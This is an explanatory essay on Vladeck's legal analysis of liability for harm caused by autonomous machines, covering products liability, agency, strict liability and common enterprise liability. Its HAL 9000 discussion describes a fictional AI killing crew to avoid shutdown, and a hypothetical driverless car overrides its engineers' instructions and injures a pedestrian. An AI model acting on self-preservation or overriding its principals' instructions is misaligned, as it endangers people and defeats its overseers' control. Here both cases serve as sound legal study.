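# Vladeck's "Machines Without Principals": who is liable when a fully autonomous machine causes harm

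## The essay and the law it starts from

*Machines Without Principals*, by David C. Vladeck, is an essay about injuries caused by machines that act on their own. It concerns American tort law, which decides when one person must pay for harm to another. Vladeck is a law professor at Georgetown University. He ran the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the US Federal Trade Commission from April 2009 to the end of 2012, and earlier spent nearly thirty years as a litigator at Public Citizen, the advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded. The Washington Law Review published the essay in March 2014, in a symposium issue on artificial intelligence and the law. Google was then testing driverless cars on public roads. They had covered hundreds of thousands of miles, with a mostly passive person in the driver's seat, and the company reported only one accident, in which another car rear-ended a Google car.

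The symposium's organisers asked Vladeck what liability rules society should adopt for such machines. He separates accidents that trace back to human error other than a driver's, such as a bad design, a badly made part or missing instructions, from accidents that nobody can trace to a person. He thinks settled law deals with the first kind well enough. For the second, he proposes strict liability shared among the machine's makers, and he also raises the idea of making the machine itself a legal person. Both ideas depend on his claim about the limits of settled law, so he devotes most of the essay to that law before turning to them.

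### Negligence, defects and agents

A person who sues over an accident usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so a careful driver who hits someone owes nothing. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. In the 1960s American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods. The rules that developed from those decisions, known as products liability, make anyone in the business of selling a product liable for injuries caused by a defect in it. In an example from Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a person who sells a used car to a neighbour is not in that business and faces only the ordinary negligence rules.

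The outcome then depends almost entirely on what counts as "defective". The usual reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a non-binding 1998 summary of judge-made rules. The Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sorts defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bad solder joint in a radar sensor. The maker is liable for it even after taking every possible care, so liability here really is strict. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit built to that design has it. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings.

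Courts have never agreed on how to recognise a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, which comes from the Institute's previous Restatement, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test of the 1998 text, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether an alternative is reasonable depends partly on its costs and benefits. Open Casebook traces the expectations test to the law of warranty and the risk-utility test to negligence. The link to negligence matters for Vladeck's later argument because asking whether a maker should reasonably have chosen another design is close to asking whether the maker was careless, even if the claim is called strict liability.

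In 2014 Vladeck called the dispute unresolved and applied both tests to his examples. He would still have to apply both today. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, says about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test, and Keating, in *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?*, describes the law as still sharply divided.

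When a plaintiff cannot say what went wrong, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer fault or a defect from the kind of accident that happened. One of Vladeck's examples is *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a 1968 California appeal about a passenger hurt when an airliner suddenly descended, perhaps because the pilots had just engaged a faulty autopilot. The court inferred that the airline was negligent but let it rebut the inference by showing that the autopilot had not caused the descent, or that something unpreventable had. In products cases, the failure must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, so a freak event may not qualify.

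The last piece is agency, which gives the essay its title. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The most common case is employment. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work. It is not liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, which lawyers call a frolic and detour. In an example from Nolo's *Frolic and Detour*, a company could be liable if its delivery driver injures someone while racing to make a delivery, but probably not if the driver shoots a guard while robbing a bank at lunchtime. Geistfeld (2024) notes that courts consider the employee's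 motive as well as the type of work.

Strictly speaking, no car fits this definition, because a car is not a person and cannot consent. Vladeck uses the terms more loosely. Today's machines, he writes, are agents or instruments of people and companies, and someone with legal capacity is behind whatever they do. He is interested in the limit on the employer's liability because a machine might one day go off on a detour of its own, as the computer HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The cases he considers first don't involve such a detour.

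### Mrs. Arnold crosses the street

Vladeck explains the law through a real accident. Just before four o'clock on 4 January 1954, in heavy rain, Henry Reuther turned left from Canal Street in New Orleans onto Burgundy Street at about 15 miles an hour. Elfriede Arnold, aged 47, was standing on the sidewalk with other pedestrians, holding a newspaper over her head to protect her hat. The others waited, but she hurried into Burgundy Street (Vladeck mistakenly says Canal Street). The court was not sure whether the front of the car hit her or she walked into its left front fender. She and her husband sued for $31,475.98, lost, and appealed.

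Their lawyers conceded that she had been negligent but relied on the doctrine of last clear chance, under which a negligent plaintiff can still recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the accident and missed it. They calculated from the car's speed, a driver's reaction time and the stopping distance that an alert Reuther would have stopped with two or three feet to spare. Janvier (1957), writing for the Louisiana Court of Appeal in *Arnold v. Reuther*, rejected the calculation because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and does not have a radar machine's ability to discover danger before it becomes apparent. The court concluded that, with any allowance for human reactions, Reuther could have done nothing to avoid the accident.

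Vladeck finds this prescient and credits the court with asking whether autonomous cars must meet a higher standard of care than human drivers. That reading is generous, because Janvier was excusing a man and used the robot as a figure of speech. Still, if Reuther escaped liability because he was human, the same excuse doesn't apply to a car. Vladeck expects the court in the first driverless-car case to drop the comparison with a reasonable person. He expects it to ask instead whether the car performed as well as most other driverless cars can, and as well as its manufacturer's own specification requires.

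An accident similar to the Arnold accident happened on 23 January 2026, when a driverless car run by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. Education Week (2026) reported that the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo said that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before contact, and that by its own model a human driver would have hit the child at 14. The company thus defended itself by comparing its car with a human driver, the standard that Vladeck expected courts to abandon. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious near a school with children present. One could ask the same of a human driver, and an investigation is not a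 verdict, but it suggests that reacting faster than a human will not settle the question of fault if the car should have been going slower.

### Fifteen feet and twelve feet

Vladeck then replaces Reuther's car with a driverless one in which Reuther is only a passenger. The car is mechanically sound and travelling at, say, 20 miles an hour. Mrs. Arnold has no negligent driver to sue, so she claims that the manufacturer should have designed the car to avoid her. The strength of her claim depends on how far away the car's sensors can detect her and on the industry's "collision avoidance" standard, the distance at which a car that detects something in its path should still be able to brake or swerve in time.

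In scenario one, the car's sensors could detect her at 15 feet, three feet more than the industry standard requires, but the car still hit her. She probably wins under either test. The consumer expectations test is met because consumers would reasonably expect a driverless car to perform at least as well as the industry standard. Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff normally has to identify a better design and prove that it was worth its price. Here she doesn't have to, because the industry has settled on 12 feet, which Vladeck takes as a judgement that the reduction in risk justifies the cost. He thinks the burden of proof would likely shift to the manufacturer, which he says would have defences, though he doesn't discuss them.

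Scenario two swaps the two distances. The industry standard is 15 feet, and the sensors do not detect her until she is 12 feet away, so most driverless cars on the market, perhaps all, would have hit her too.

The consumer expectations test could now favor either side. There had been much hype about driverless cars, including forecasts that they would end accidents, and a jury influenced by it might decide that the designers could have done better. Complying with an industry standard would not necessarily protect the manufacturer from liability, because Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats, that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting available safety devices. On the other hand, people's expectations mostly follow what is already on sale, and manufacturers can lower them through advertising. Vladeck thinks it a stretch to say that consumers expect a car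 to stop for someone who darts out right in front of it. A judge might not let the jury apply the test at all, since the California Supreme Court warned in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) against using it in cases that involve complicated design considerations.

The risk-utility test is hard for her to meet for a different reason, the expense of proof. She must show that cutting the stopping distance from 15 feet to 12 would prevent accidents costing at least as much as the redesign. Suppose the redesign adds $200 to the price of each car. If it prevents one million-dollar injury for every 10,000 cars, it saves $100 a car and she loses, but if it prevents one for every 2,000, it saves $500 a car and she wins. To establish figures like these, she would need an engineer to testify that the improvement is feasible and probably an economist to testify that it is worth its cost. The manufacturer's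 experts would reply that the design already pushes the limits of technology.

They might be right on Vladeck's numbers. Stopping from 20 miles an hour in 15 feet takes a steady deceleration of about 0.9 g (nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), with no delay before the brakes engage. Stopping in 12 feet takes about 1.1 g, more than most road cars can achieve on dry asphalt. But Vladeck considers only one alternative design here, a shorter stopping distance. Her engineer would do better to start with sensors that detected her three feet sooner or software that slowed the car beside a crowded sidewalk, either of which would have worked just as well.

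Her chances would also depend on where she sued. Vladeck quotes the California rule from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) but does not apply it to her case. Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule would move much of the burden that worries Vladeck from Mrs. Arnold to the company, so his pessimism about scenario two fits the Restatement's version of risk-utility better than California's.

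The two scenarios differ in how well other driverless cars perform. Vladeck predicts that driverless cars will be held to a higher standard than human drivers, but the performance of other driverless cars will largely set that standard. If the whole industry builds cars whose sensors don't reach far enough, a pedestrian in Mrs. Arnold's position may recover nothing.

### Broken parts, and how far the law reaches

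Her claim would be much more likely to succeed if a part had failed. If a laser sensor broke down before the accident and did not meet the manufacturer's specification, she would only need to link the failure to the collision. In some states she could go to trial without physical evidence of a defect by showing that a component malfunctioned even though its users had maintained it properly and used it as intended. Such a claim can still fail if there is another credible explanation for the accident. In *Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), the plaintiffs blamed an autopilot for the crash of a military cargo plane and had some evidence that it had malfunctioned. The court rejected the claim because it found it equally credible that the crew had loaded the plane badly and a strong gust had brought it down, which was consistent with the flight data recorder.

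Software complicates the list of defendants. Courts had generally treated computer code as a service, so complaints about bad code were usually breach of warranty claims between buyer and supplier. Vladeck saw this changing as software came to run cars and planes that injured third parties. An injured pedestrian could in any case sue the car's manufacturer, which could then try to recover from the software company under their contract. Vladeck also expected some claims about training, particularly against makers of cars that require the person in the driver's seat to stay alert and take over.

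Vladeck therefore concludes that truly autonomous cars are unlikely to strain products liability law. He means that courts already have the categories and tests they need to decide Mrs. Arnold's case, though she may well recover nothing in scenario two. He expects the cars' own data to help explain many accidents. Casey (2020) goes further in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, arguing that courts can infer fault from such detailed logs and have no need to upend conventional liability. Vladeck limits his conclusion to cases where someone can trace the failure, or reasonably impute it, to an identifiable person or company.

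## Machines that act for no one and harm that cannot be traced

Vladeck begins his case for a new liability rule by describing machines that he thinks don't need one. An autopilot or a surgical robot may outperform any human, but people designed and programmed it, its decisions trace back to what they put into it, and someone can usually take over the controls. Vladeck calls such machines semi-autonomous at most and treats them as tools. He notes that in the lawsuits over the da Vinci surgical robot, nobody has claimed that the robot itself was liable.

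Vladeck calls a machine fully autonomous if it senses, decides and acts without human involvement. He thought driverless cars and independent drones might come first. Part of his definition is in a footnote, where he says the machine need not be able to choose to break a rule. Its programming only has to leave some of its behavior undetermined, so that it must learn to handle cases its programmers never considered. Most software built by machine learning would meet that condition today, so the bar is much lower than his main example suggests.

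### HAL 9000 as a runaway employee

That example is HAL 9000, the computer that runs most of a spaceship's operations in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). On the way to Jupiter, HAL warns the two astronauts who are awake, Dave and Frank, that an antenna is about to fail. They begin to doubt HAL and agree to shut it down if the warning proves wrong, but HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips through a window. It kills Frank on a spacewalk, turns off the life support of three sleeping crew members and refuses to let Dave back in. Dave gets in and disconnects HAL.

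Vladeck supposes that the companies behind HAL had built in a rule against harming humans and that HAL taught itself to defy it. He argues that an agent who defies the principal's instructions and acts on its own is no longer an agent, so at some point before the killings HAL was no longer anyone's agent. If a defective part, design or program caused the deaths, existing law would almost certainly make HAL's creators pay. But the deaths might instead be an unforeseen by-product of teaching a machine to think. If Dave came home and sued over the four deaths in that case, HAL could not be the defendant, because it is not a legal person. A federal appeals court remarked in 1984, in a case about a defective pitching machine, that "robots cannot be sued". Vladeck doubts that it would be fair to hold the companies liable when the machine had overridden their instructions, and he asks what legal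 theory would let a court do so.

Vladeck admits that it is hard to think of a machine as anything other than somebody's agent, and says only that HAL "at least arguably" ended its agency by deciding to harm people. But employment law doesn't fully support this argument, because an employee on a frolic is still an employee. A delivery driver who robs a bank at lunchtime may still be working for the company that afternoon, though the company isn't liable for the robbery. The victim can also sue the driver. Dave's difficulty arises because he cannot sue HAL, and he would have it even if HAL had never left its job.

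It isn't clear that HAL acted outside its job. The frolic rule covers only conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, and HAL tells Dave that the plan to disconnect it jeopardises the mission. Vladeck reports this, but he also says that HAL was trying to get the secret of the mission out of the astronauts, which gets the film backwards. A recording that plays after the shutdown reveals that HAL was the only one of the three who knew the secret. An employee who kills colleagues to protect the employer's secret project has committed murder, but arguably with the employer's purpose in mind. Vladeck's better evidence is that HAL also wanted to survive, but a mixed motive does not obviously satisfy a rule that requires the employee to have no intent to serve "any purpose" of the employer.

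A more basic objection comes from a comment in the Restatement of Agency, quoted by Lior (2020) in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. According to the comment, programs are instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways that no designer or user anticipated. If that is right, HAL was never an agent and so could not stop being one, and its users would have the same legal position as the users of any other faulty instrument. Lior wants the rule changed, and points out that the comment dates from 2006 and describes programs "at present". Vladeck takes the frolic rule from this Restatement but doesn't discuss the comment.

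### Mrs. Arnold's third accident

Vladeck then returns to the example of Mrs. Arnold, who again darts out in front of a driverless car. This time its designers have programmed it to avoid hitting a human whatever the consequences. The car could swerve, which would probably spare her but would also probably send it into a brick wall, with some risk to the people inside the car. Or it could brake hard, but it might not stop before reaching her, and the car close behind might run into it. The engineers have already instructed the car to brake and steer into the wall, because the car is strong enough to take the impact without unreasonable risk to its occupants.

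The car instead brakes gently, stays clear of the wall and the car behind, and injures Mrs. Arnold. Vladeck calls this a more benign form of the HAL question. A machine may learn to adapt its instructions to circumstances nobody foresaw, or may take on values its makers never tried to give it.

Vladeck thinks she would struggle with every kind of products liability claim. He rules out a manufacturing defect because the car's mechanical features worked perfectly. The consumer expectations test is unlikely to help her, since jurors would hardly have expectations about such an unusual case. The risk-utility test would probably require her to propose a better design, so she would need the same costly experts as in her earlier accidents, this time for an event that may never happen again. The jury might even think the car made a sensible choice. She also cannot argue for a return to human drivers,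 given that the United States had more than 5.3 million crashes and 32,000 road deaths in 2011.

Vladeck's reason for dismissing the manufacturing defect claim does not fit his own definition, which covers products that don't conform to the manufacturer's specifications or requirements and isn't limited to mechanical parts. The makers required this car to steer into the wall, and it didn't. If the driving software counts as a component, the plaintiff might also bring the malfunction claim that some states allow without physical evidence of a defect.

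The manufacturer would reply that this car is the learning system it designed and that every other car of the model would have done the same, so any flaw lies in the design. This argument has some force if all the cars run identical software. It is weaker if each car keeps learning on its own, because a car that has drifted from its instructions then looks much like one with a manufacturing defect, such as a bad solder joint.

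Even if the reply succeeds, she can still claim that the car's design was defective, and her position there is stronger than Vladeck allows. She would have to propose a better design, but it is roughly the one the engineers thought they had built, in which the order to avoid people overrides whatever the car has learned. Her expert might suggest a separate emergency system that the learned software cannot override. The company could dispute whether that system would work or what it would cost, but she would not have to explain why the car braked gently.

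The praise for the car's choice is also hard to reconcile with the facts Vladeck gives. He writes that the car "applies its brakes gently", but a page later the paper describes "swift and decisive action to minimize the harm to Mrs. Arnold". The engineers had also judged that hitting the wall was acceptably safe for the passengers, so the car injured a pedestrian to avoid a risk its designers had accepted. A jury that heard this might well side with Mrs. Arnold. Vladeck says only that it is uncertain whether she would recover damages, but that was also uncertain in her second accident, in which no machine had acted against instructions.

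### Having no principal and having no explanation

Vladeck's second question was supposed to concern injuries "wholly untraceable and unattributable to the hand of man". Mrs. Arnold's third accident is an odd example, because the car is unusual only in that it did not follow its instructions. We know what those instructions were, what the car did instead and roughly what that achieved.

Vladeck conflates a machine that has no principal with an accident that has no traceable cause. He concludes that products liability will be adequate so long as people can think of these machines as agents, as if harm caused by a machine without a principal must also be impossible to explain. Either can happen without the other. On his account, HAL acts for no one, but an investigation might find that its programmers had given it conflicting orders, which is roughly how the sequel, *2010*, explains the killings.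 The harm would then be traceable, and the programmers could be liable. Conversely, a car that is acting for its owner, driving them to work and obeying every instruction, might hit someone for a reason that no engineer can reconstruct.

The confusion matters because manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not those products are their agents. A company pays for a fire started by its defective toaster, although nobody regards the toaster as its agent. If a machine had no principal, its victim could not use vicarious liability but could still bring a claim over a defective product. That claim would fail if the victim lacked the evidence to show a defect.

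### Toyota and the null set

Vladeck concedes that there may turn out to be no untraceable cases. When a type of product fails fairly often and in a similar way, courts infer a defect even if engineers cannot find one. His example is the litigation over Toyota and Lexus cars that drivers said sped up by themselves and could not be stopped. Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints. Engineers searched exhaustively but found no specific defect, though there were many theories, including tiny threads of tin growing inside the electronics.

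In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million to plaintiffs suing Toyota even though, by Vladeck's account, they could not isolate the cause. Earlier that month a federal court in California had refused to throw out a claim by a Camry driver, Mrs. St. John, who could not identify a precise software fault or prove that the car's fail-safe mechanisms had failed. Toyota argued that the only reasonable inference was that she had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, but the court held that her testimony and other evidence, much of it from experts, could persuade a reasonable jury that the car was to blame. Toyota settled the owners' claims for economic loss for $1.3 billion and other relief, then took steps to settle some 400 injury cases.

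These cases involved ordinary cars with human drivers, so they show that harm can be hard to explain even without autonomy. They also show that a missing explanation need not defeat a plaintiff's claim. But they were easier than Mrs. Arnold's case in one respect. The St. John court was deciding between the driver and the car, so evidence that cleared the driver suggested that the car was at fault. With a driverless car, everyone agrees that the car caused the harm, and the dispute is over whether its behavior was a defect.

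The Toyota plaintiffs could also point to thousands of similar complaints. Vladeck reserves his new rule for rare failures that nobody can trace to a defect and that conflict with how the designers meant the machine to decide. He doubts that the existing inference covers such failures, but his doubt may concede too much to manufacturers. Cars of one model often share their software, so engineers can run the recorded data from a single crash through it again to see whether the behaviour recurs, which would show that the accident was not a one-off.

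Casey would not wait for a pattern before inferring fault. He argues that nobody has to find the faulty line of code if the machine's own logs support the inference. He is disputing a broad consensus that robots are too complex for fault-based rules, and his introduction lists Vladeck in a long footnote of writers on the subject without singling him out.

His case study is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, began to change lanes at 12 miles an hour. When a minivan ahead slowed down, the Cruise car moved back towards its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking unsafely. He sued General Motors in January 2018, and his complaint accused the car itself of driving negligently, probably the first such accusation in an American court filing,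 according to Casey. A court can judge that accusation without examining the software, by asking where the car and the motorcycle were, how fast each was moving, and whether a careful driver would have gone back into that lane. The Santa Monica collision of January 2026 raised a similar question about how cautiously the Waymo car had been driving.

Casey's method would help Mrs. Arnold a good deal in her third accident. The log would show that the car detected a pedestrian and could have braked harder but did not. She would still have to get the log from the company that holds it and persuade the court that the company is liable for driving that would be careless in a human. Employment law already has a way to hold a company liable for such driving, but only if someone can be treated as the car's employer.

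### Finding a principal after all

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, thinks the liability gap Vladeck describes is real. Negligence covers risks that the defendant should have foreseen, and machines that rewrite their own behaviour will do things that neither designers nor users could foresee. The rules for wild animals and explosives don't fit either, because a driverless car may well be safer than the driver it replaces. The loss would then stay with the victim. Huberman objects that someone who may have to pay for the harm caused by doing a job badly could escape liability by sending a machine to do it instead.

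Huberman would treat the machine as an employee for this one purpose. A court would first ask whether the machine's outward behaviour fell below the standard of a reasonable person. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and injures a pedestrian has behaved negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. The court would then ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the machine's task. If the answer to both is yes, whoever deployed the machine is liable. Huberman calls the machine a "pure legal agent", which can create liabilities for its deployer but has no rights, duties or debts of its own. He acknowledges that this is a legal fiction and says that it implies nothing about whether machines have minds.

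He also answers Vladeck's claim that agency may break down when a machine decides for itself what to do. He replies that employers are often liable for acts they never authorised, and even for acts they prohibited. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay, although the act served none of its purposes, because drunken sailors crossing the drydock were a characteristic risk of running a ship. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's home liable for sexual abuse by an employee because the job itself had greatly increased the risk.

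This reply relies partly on Canadian law and on a broader test than the one Vladeck cites, so it may carry less weight in a court that asks whether the act served the employer's purpose. The difference hardly matters for driverless cars, because a car that brakes too gently on the way to its passenger's destination resembles a chauffeur who drives badly, and employers are liable for bad driving under either test. Huberman does leave room for a real frolic. In his example, a car programmed to experiment with energy efficiency starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery and kills a passenger with carbon monoxide, which may be too remote from the risks of driving.

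Vladeck's scheme would not guarantee Mrs. Arnold compensation, however. If the jury agreed with him that the car had made a reasonable choice, the car would have committed no wrong, and there would be no liability to pass on to the deployer. If her original accident happened again with a car that reacted no faster than Henry Reuther did, she would probably lose again.

Lior goes further and wants the human principal to be strictly liable. Lior's article addresses the same problem as Vladeck's essay more than the essay itself, and its discussion of manufacturing defects cites him only on a side point about rival explanations for an accident. Lior compares an AI system to an agent who has no money. The victim can get nothing from the agent and so turns to the principal, who can also take precautions and buy insurance. Lior thinks the other proposed comparisons, to products, animals, slaves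 and children, all reduce to this arrangement, because in each of them a human has to answer for something that cannot pay.

Both proposals then require identifying the principal. Lior's candidates include the machine's owners, operators, designers, trainers and programmers, and Lior considers the difficulty of choosing among them manageable. Huberman deliberately leaves the choice open. He says the user is the more natural employer, because the machine does the user's work, but he also sees a case for the companies that designed and distributed it, since they built in its aims. In Mrs. Arnold's case, the principal could be either Reuther, who was sitting in the car, or the car's manufacturer, and the analogy with employment does not determine which.

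California has since removed part of the problem by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. HAL's makers could not use that defence in California, but they could still dispute causation and whether they should have foreseen the harm. Dave would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground of liability, so the statute does not help him if nobody can work out what went wrong.

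## Strict liability without a defect, and who would pay

Vladeck wants courts to make the companies behind a driverless car pay when the car fails and injures someone but nobody can reasonably blame its manufacture or design. He describes this as strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" and would limit it to these few cases.

Vladeck argues for strict liability because driverless cars are so advanced that we expect them not to fail. He cannot rely on the strict liability that courts already impose for explosives and other abnormal dangers, since driverless cars should be safer than the cars they replace. He also rejects negligence and the risk-utility test for these cases, because an injured person would find either one difficult or impossible to satisfy. This liability would work as a kind of insurance that courts would compel the makers to provide.

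Vladeck's proposal differs from the no-fault schemes that some American states adopted for ordinary car accidents in the 1970s. As he describes them, those schemes replace lawsuits with compulsory insurance. He would keep lawsuits but change what the plaintiff has to prove. He says no-fault schemes have not cut costs as their supporters expected, though driverless cars may revive interest in them.

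### When the rule would apply

Earlier in the essay Vladeck describes the rule differently, saying that the only feasible approach is to infer a defect from the accident itself, even if there is "compelling evidence that cuts against a defect theory". He calls this a restatement of *res ipsa loquitur*, but it goes well beyond that doctrine, which left the airline in *Nelson* free to rebut the inference. If compelling evidence cannot defeat the inference, the maker is in effect liable whether or not the machine was defective.

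The later version is more candid because a court can make the company pay without declaring a defect it has no evidence for. This could matter in practice, since declaring the car defective gives every other owner of that model an argument for a refund, while making the company pay decides only who bears one loss.

Vladeck also leaves the limits of the rule unclear. In one place he confines it to failures that cannot reasonably be attributed to manufacture or design, but elsewhere he would apply it whenever it is "impossible or impracticable" to assign fault. The second wording might cover Mrs. Arnold's accident with the 12-foot sensors, where everyone knew what had happened and her problem was the cost of experts. Most of the essay supports the first, narrower wording.

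On that reading, though, a victim can be better off if nobody understands the accident. Mrs. Arnold may get nothing if the sensors detect her too late, because the company can explain the crash and defend the design, but she is compensated if the car brakes gently for no reason anyone can find. The company would therefore have an incentive to build cars whose decisions its engineers can reconstruct, which is probably good. But it would also hold most of the evidence, and it would want to present any cause it found as a reasonable limit of the design.

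### Four reasons for making someone pay

Vladeck's first reason is fairness to people injured through no fault of their own, who should not have to bear a loss just because its cause can't be explained. This is persuasive when the injured person is a pedestrian waiting on the sidewalk, but Mrs. Arnold is a poor example because she was careless herself.

Most states would now reduce Mrs. Arnold's damages to reflect her own carelessness, and the California Supreme Court extended that approach to strict products liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A jury in a case like *Daly* can weigh the plaintiff's carelessness against a defect, but Vladeck's rule would hold the company liable with no fault or defect to compare. Taken literally, a comparison of fault would assign all of it to Mrs. Arnold and leave her with no damages. A court would need some other way to divide the loss, and Vladeck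 doesn't suggest one.

His second reason is that the makers can absorb the cost or spread it among their customers through prices, while the victim can do neither. Those customers also benefit from the safer product. That seems right, but it applies equally to accidents that engineers can trace to the limitations of a reasonable design. If the ability to spread losses justifies strict liability, it is hard to see why the rule should cover only accidents that no one can explain.

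The third reason is the cost of litigation. Vladeck would rather spend money on the injured than on lawyers and experts, and he suggests that Toyota may have settled its acceleration cases because fighting them would have cost more, even if it won. But before Mrs. Arnold can use the new rule, someone has to establish that no defect explains the crash, which will often take the same engineers and much of the same evidence as a defect claim.

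Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, raises this objection to Jessica Allain's similar scheme for medical AI. Allain's scheme would impose a form of collective liability only after a panel of experts had ruled out a hardware failure. Chan worries that this step would take time and money and make recovery less certain.

A court could avoid some of the expense by letting Mrs. Arnold argue that the car either had a defect or failed for an unknown reason, without having to say which. The manufacturer would owe her the same amount either way, so the parties would argue mainly about whether the car had failed at all. This might be a better rule than the one Vladeck proposes, but it would replace much of products liability law, which he says is working well.

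Finally, Vladeck argues that a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an uncertain search for fault. That argument supports any clear rule, including one under which makers never pay for untraceable harm. His own rule is predictable only if companies can tell in advance which accidents a court will call untraceable. He also expects such accidents to be "few and far between", and if he is right, paying for them would do little to help or hinder the industry.

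Fairness to the victim and the spreading of losses seem to me by far the strongest of the four reasons, and neither depends on the cause being unknown.

### From the manufacturer to everyone who built the car

Without a special rule, the car's manufacturer would probably pay all the damages. It is the usual defendant in a products case, and it can add what amounts to an insurance premium to the car's price. It could normally try to recover some of the money from a supplier, but it would need evidence that the supplier's part caused the accident, and in these cases there isn't any. Vladeck thinks it would be unfair to charge the owner, who did nothing to cause the accident, though he admits that compulsory owners' insurance might be the simplest answer if the premiums were low enough.

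Vladeck doubts that the car manufacturer alone should pay. The sensors, computers and driving software may be the parts most prone to undetectable failure, and other companies may have made them. If those companies never share the cost, they also have less reason to improve their products.

His solution adapts a doctrine called common enterprise liability, which the Federal Trade Commission, his former employer, often uses against groups of related companies engaged in fraud. Sundholm (2025) describes the leading case, *FTC v. Tax Club* (2014), in which customers accused a set of interrelated companies of deceptive marketing. The companies objected that the complaint grouped them together instead of listing what each had done. The court allowed the complaint because each member of a common enterprise can be liable for what the others do. Courts decide whether companies form a common enterprise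 by looking for signs such as shared offices and staff, common control and mingled funds.

Vladeck drops most of this. In his version, the companies need only work towards a common end, which is to design, program and manufacture a driverless car and its parts, and no one has to have done anything wrong. He keeps joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the full amount from any member of the group.

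Vladeck admits that this is a substantial departure, and it may be larger than he suggests. Courts treat the companies in a fraud case as one because they operate as one. A firm that sells laser sensors to five competing carmakers has its own offices and money, and it has no control over how any of them builds a car. The old doctrine gives Vladeck a name and a precedent for joint liability, but his arguments about cost and incentives have to justify making the sensor firm pay.

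As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 driverless cars a year, and they cause five injuries whose cause can't be traced, costing $2 million each. The total is $10 million, or $100 a car. If the manufacturer alone is liable, it adds $100 to the price of each car. If the manufacturer, the software company and the sensor company split the cost 50:30:20, they pay $50, $30 and $20 a car. The buyer still pays an extra $100 if the suppliers raise their prices to match.

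Sharing liability does change the incentives. Suppose the software company could prevent two of the five injuries, and so save $4 million in damages, by spending $1 million a year on testing. If the manufacturer bears all the liability, the software company saves nothing by testing and will test only if the manufacturer pays for it. If the software company bears 30% of the liability, it saves $1.2 million and has a reason to test even without that payment. But if the testing cost $1.5 million, the software company would again need the manufacturer's money, even though the testing would still save $4 million in damages. Sharing liability helps most when the companies cannot easily write a good contract, perhaps because nobody knows which tests would work.

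Joint liability also protects the victims if a company fails. If only the manufacturer were liable and it went bankrupt, the victims might recover nothing, but in a common enterprise they could collect from the other two companies. The drawback is that the sensor company, whose share is $2 million, could have to pay all $10 million and would need enough insurance to cover it.

Vladeck does not explain how to arrive at a split like 50:30:20, which is the largest practical gap in his scheme. Joint liability is usually divided by fault, but the scheme assumes that nobody can determine fault. The companies could set the shares by contract, but the strongest of them would then have the most influence over the terms.

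In a footnote, Vladeck compares his scheme to the American fund for vaccine injuries. A 1986 law taxed vaccines to compensate people injured by them, without requiring proof of fault. Claimants who find the compensation inadequate can then sue the manufacturer, but the fund resolves most cases without litigation. It avoids the problem of dividing liability among companies because the tax fixes what each one pays.

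The comparison helps Vladeck less than it seems to, because Congress created the fund as a no-fault scheme and he wants courts to create a rule that isn't one. The fund was also a bargain in which vaccine makers gave up money for protection from lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), which Vladeck cites, the Supreme Court held that the law creating the fund bars claims that a vaccine's side effects came from a defective design. But under Vladeck's proposal, carmakers would pay for injuries whose cause can't be traced and would still be liable for every defect.

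### Hospitals as a common enterprise

Writers on medical AI have followed the idea of a common enterprise most closely. Chan takes it directly from Vladeck and would treat physicians, hospitals and the manufacturers of clinical AI systems as one enterprise, strictly liable to an injured patient. The patient would not have to work out which of them was responsible.

Vladeck's enterprise includes only those who build the machine, while Chan's also includes those who use it. Including users makes sense in a hospital because a physician may be able to question the software's answer, whereas a passenger in a driverless car does nothing. Chan also notes that physicians benefit from the technology.

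Sundholm also starts from Vladeck and makes two changes. One requires courts to divide liability proportionally among the members, because a powerful hospital system could otherwise push most of it onto developers and clinicians. The members could propose the shares, or a panel of experts could set them. Sundholm concedes that a panel would find this incredibly difficult, for the same reasons that make fault so hard to determine.

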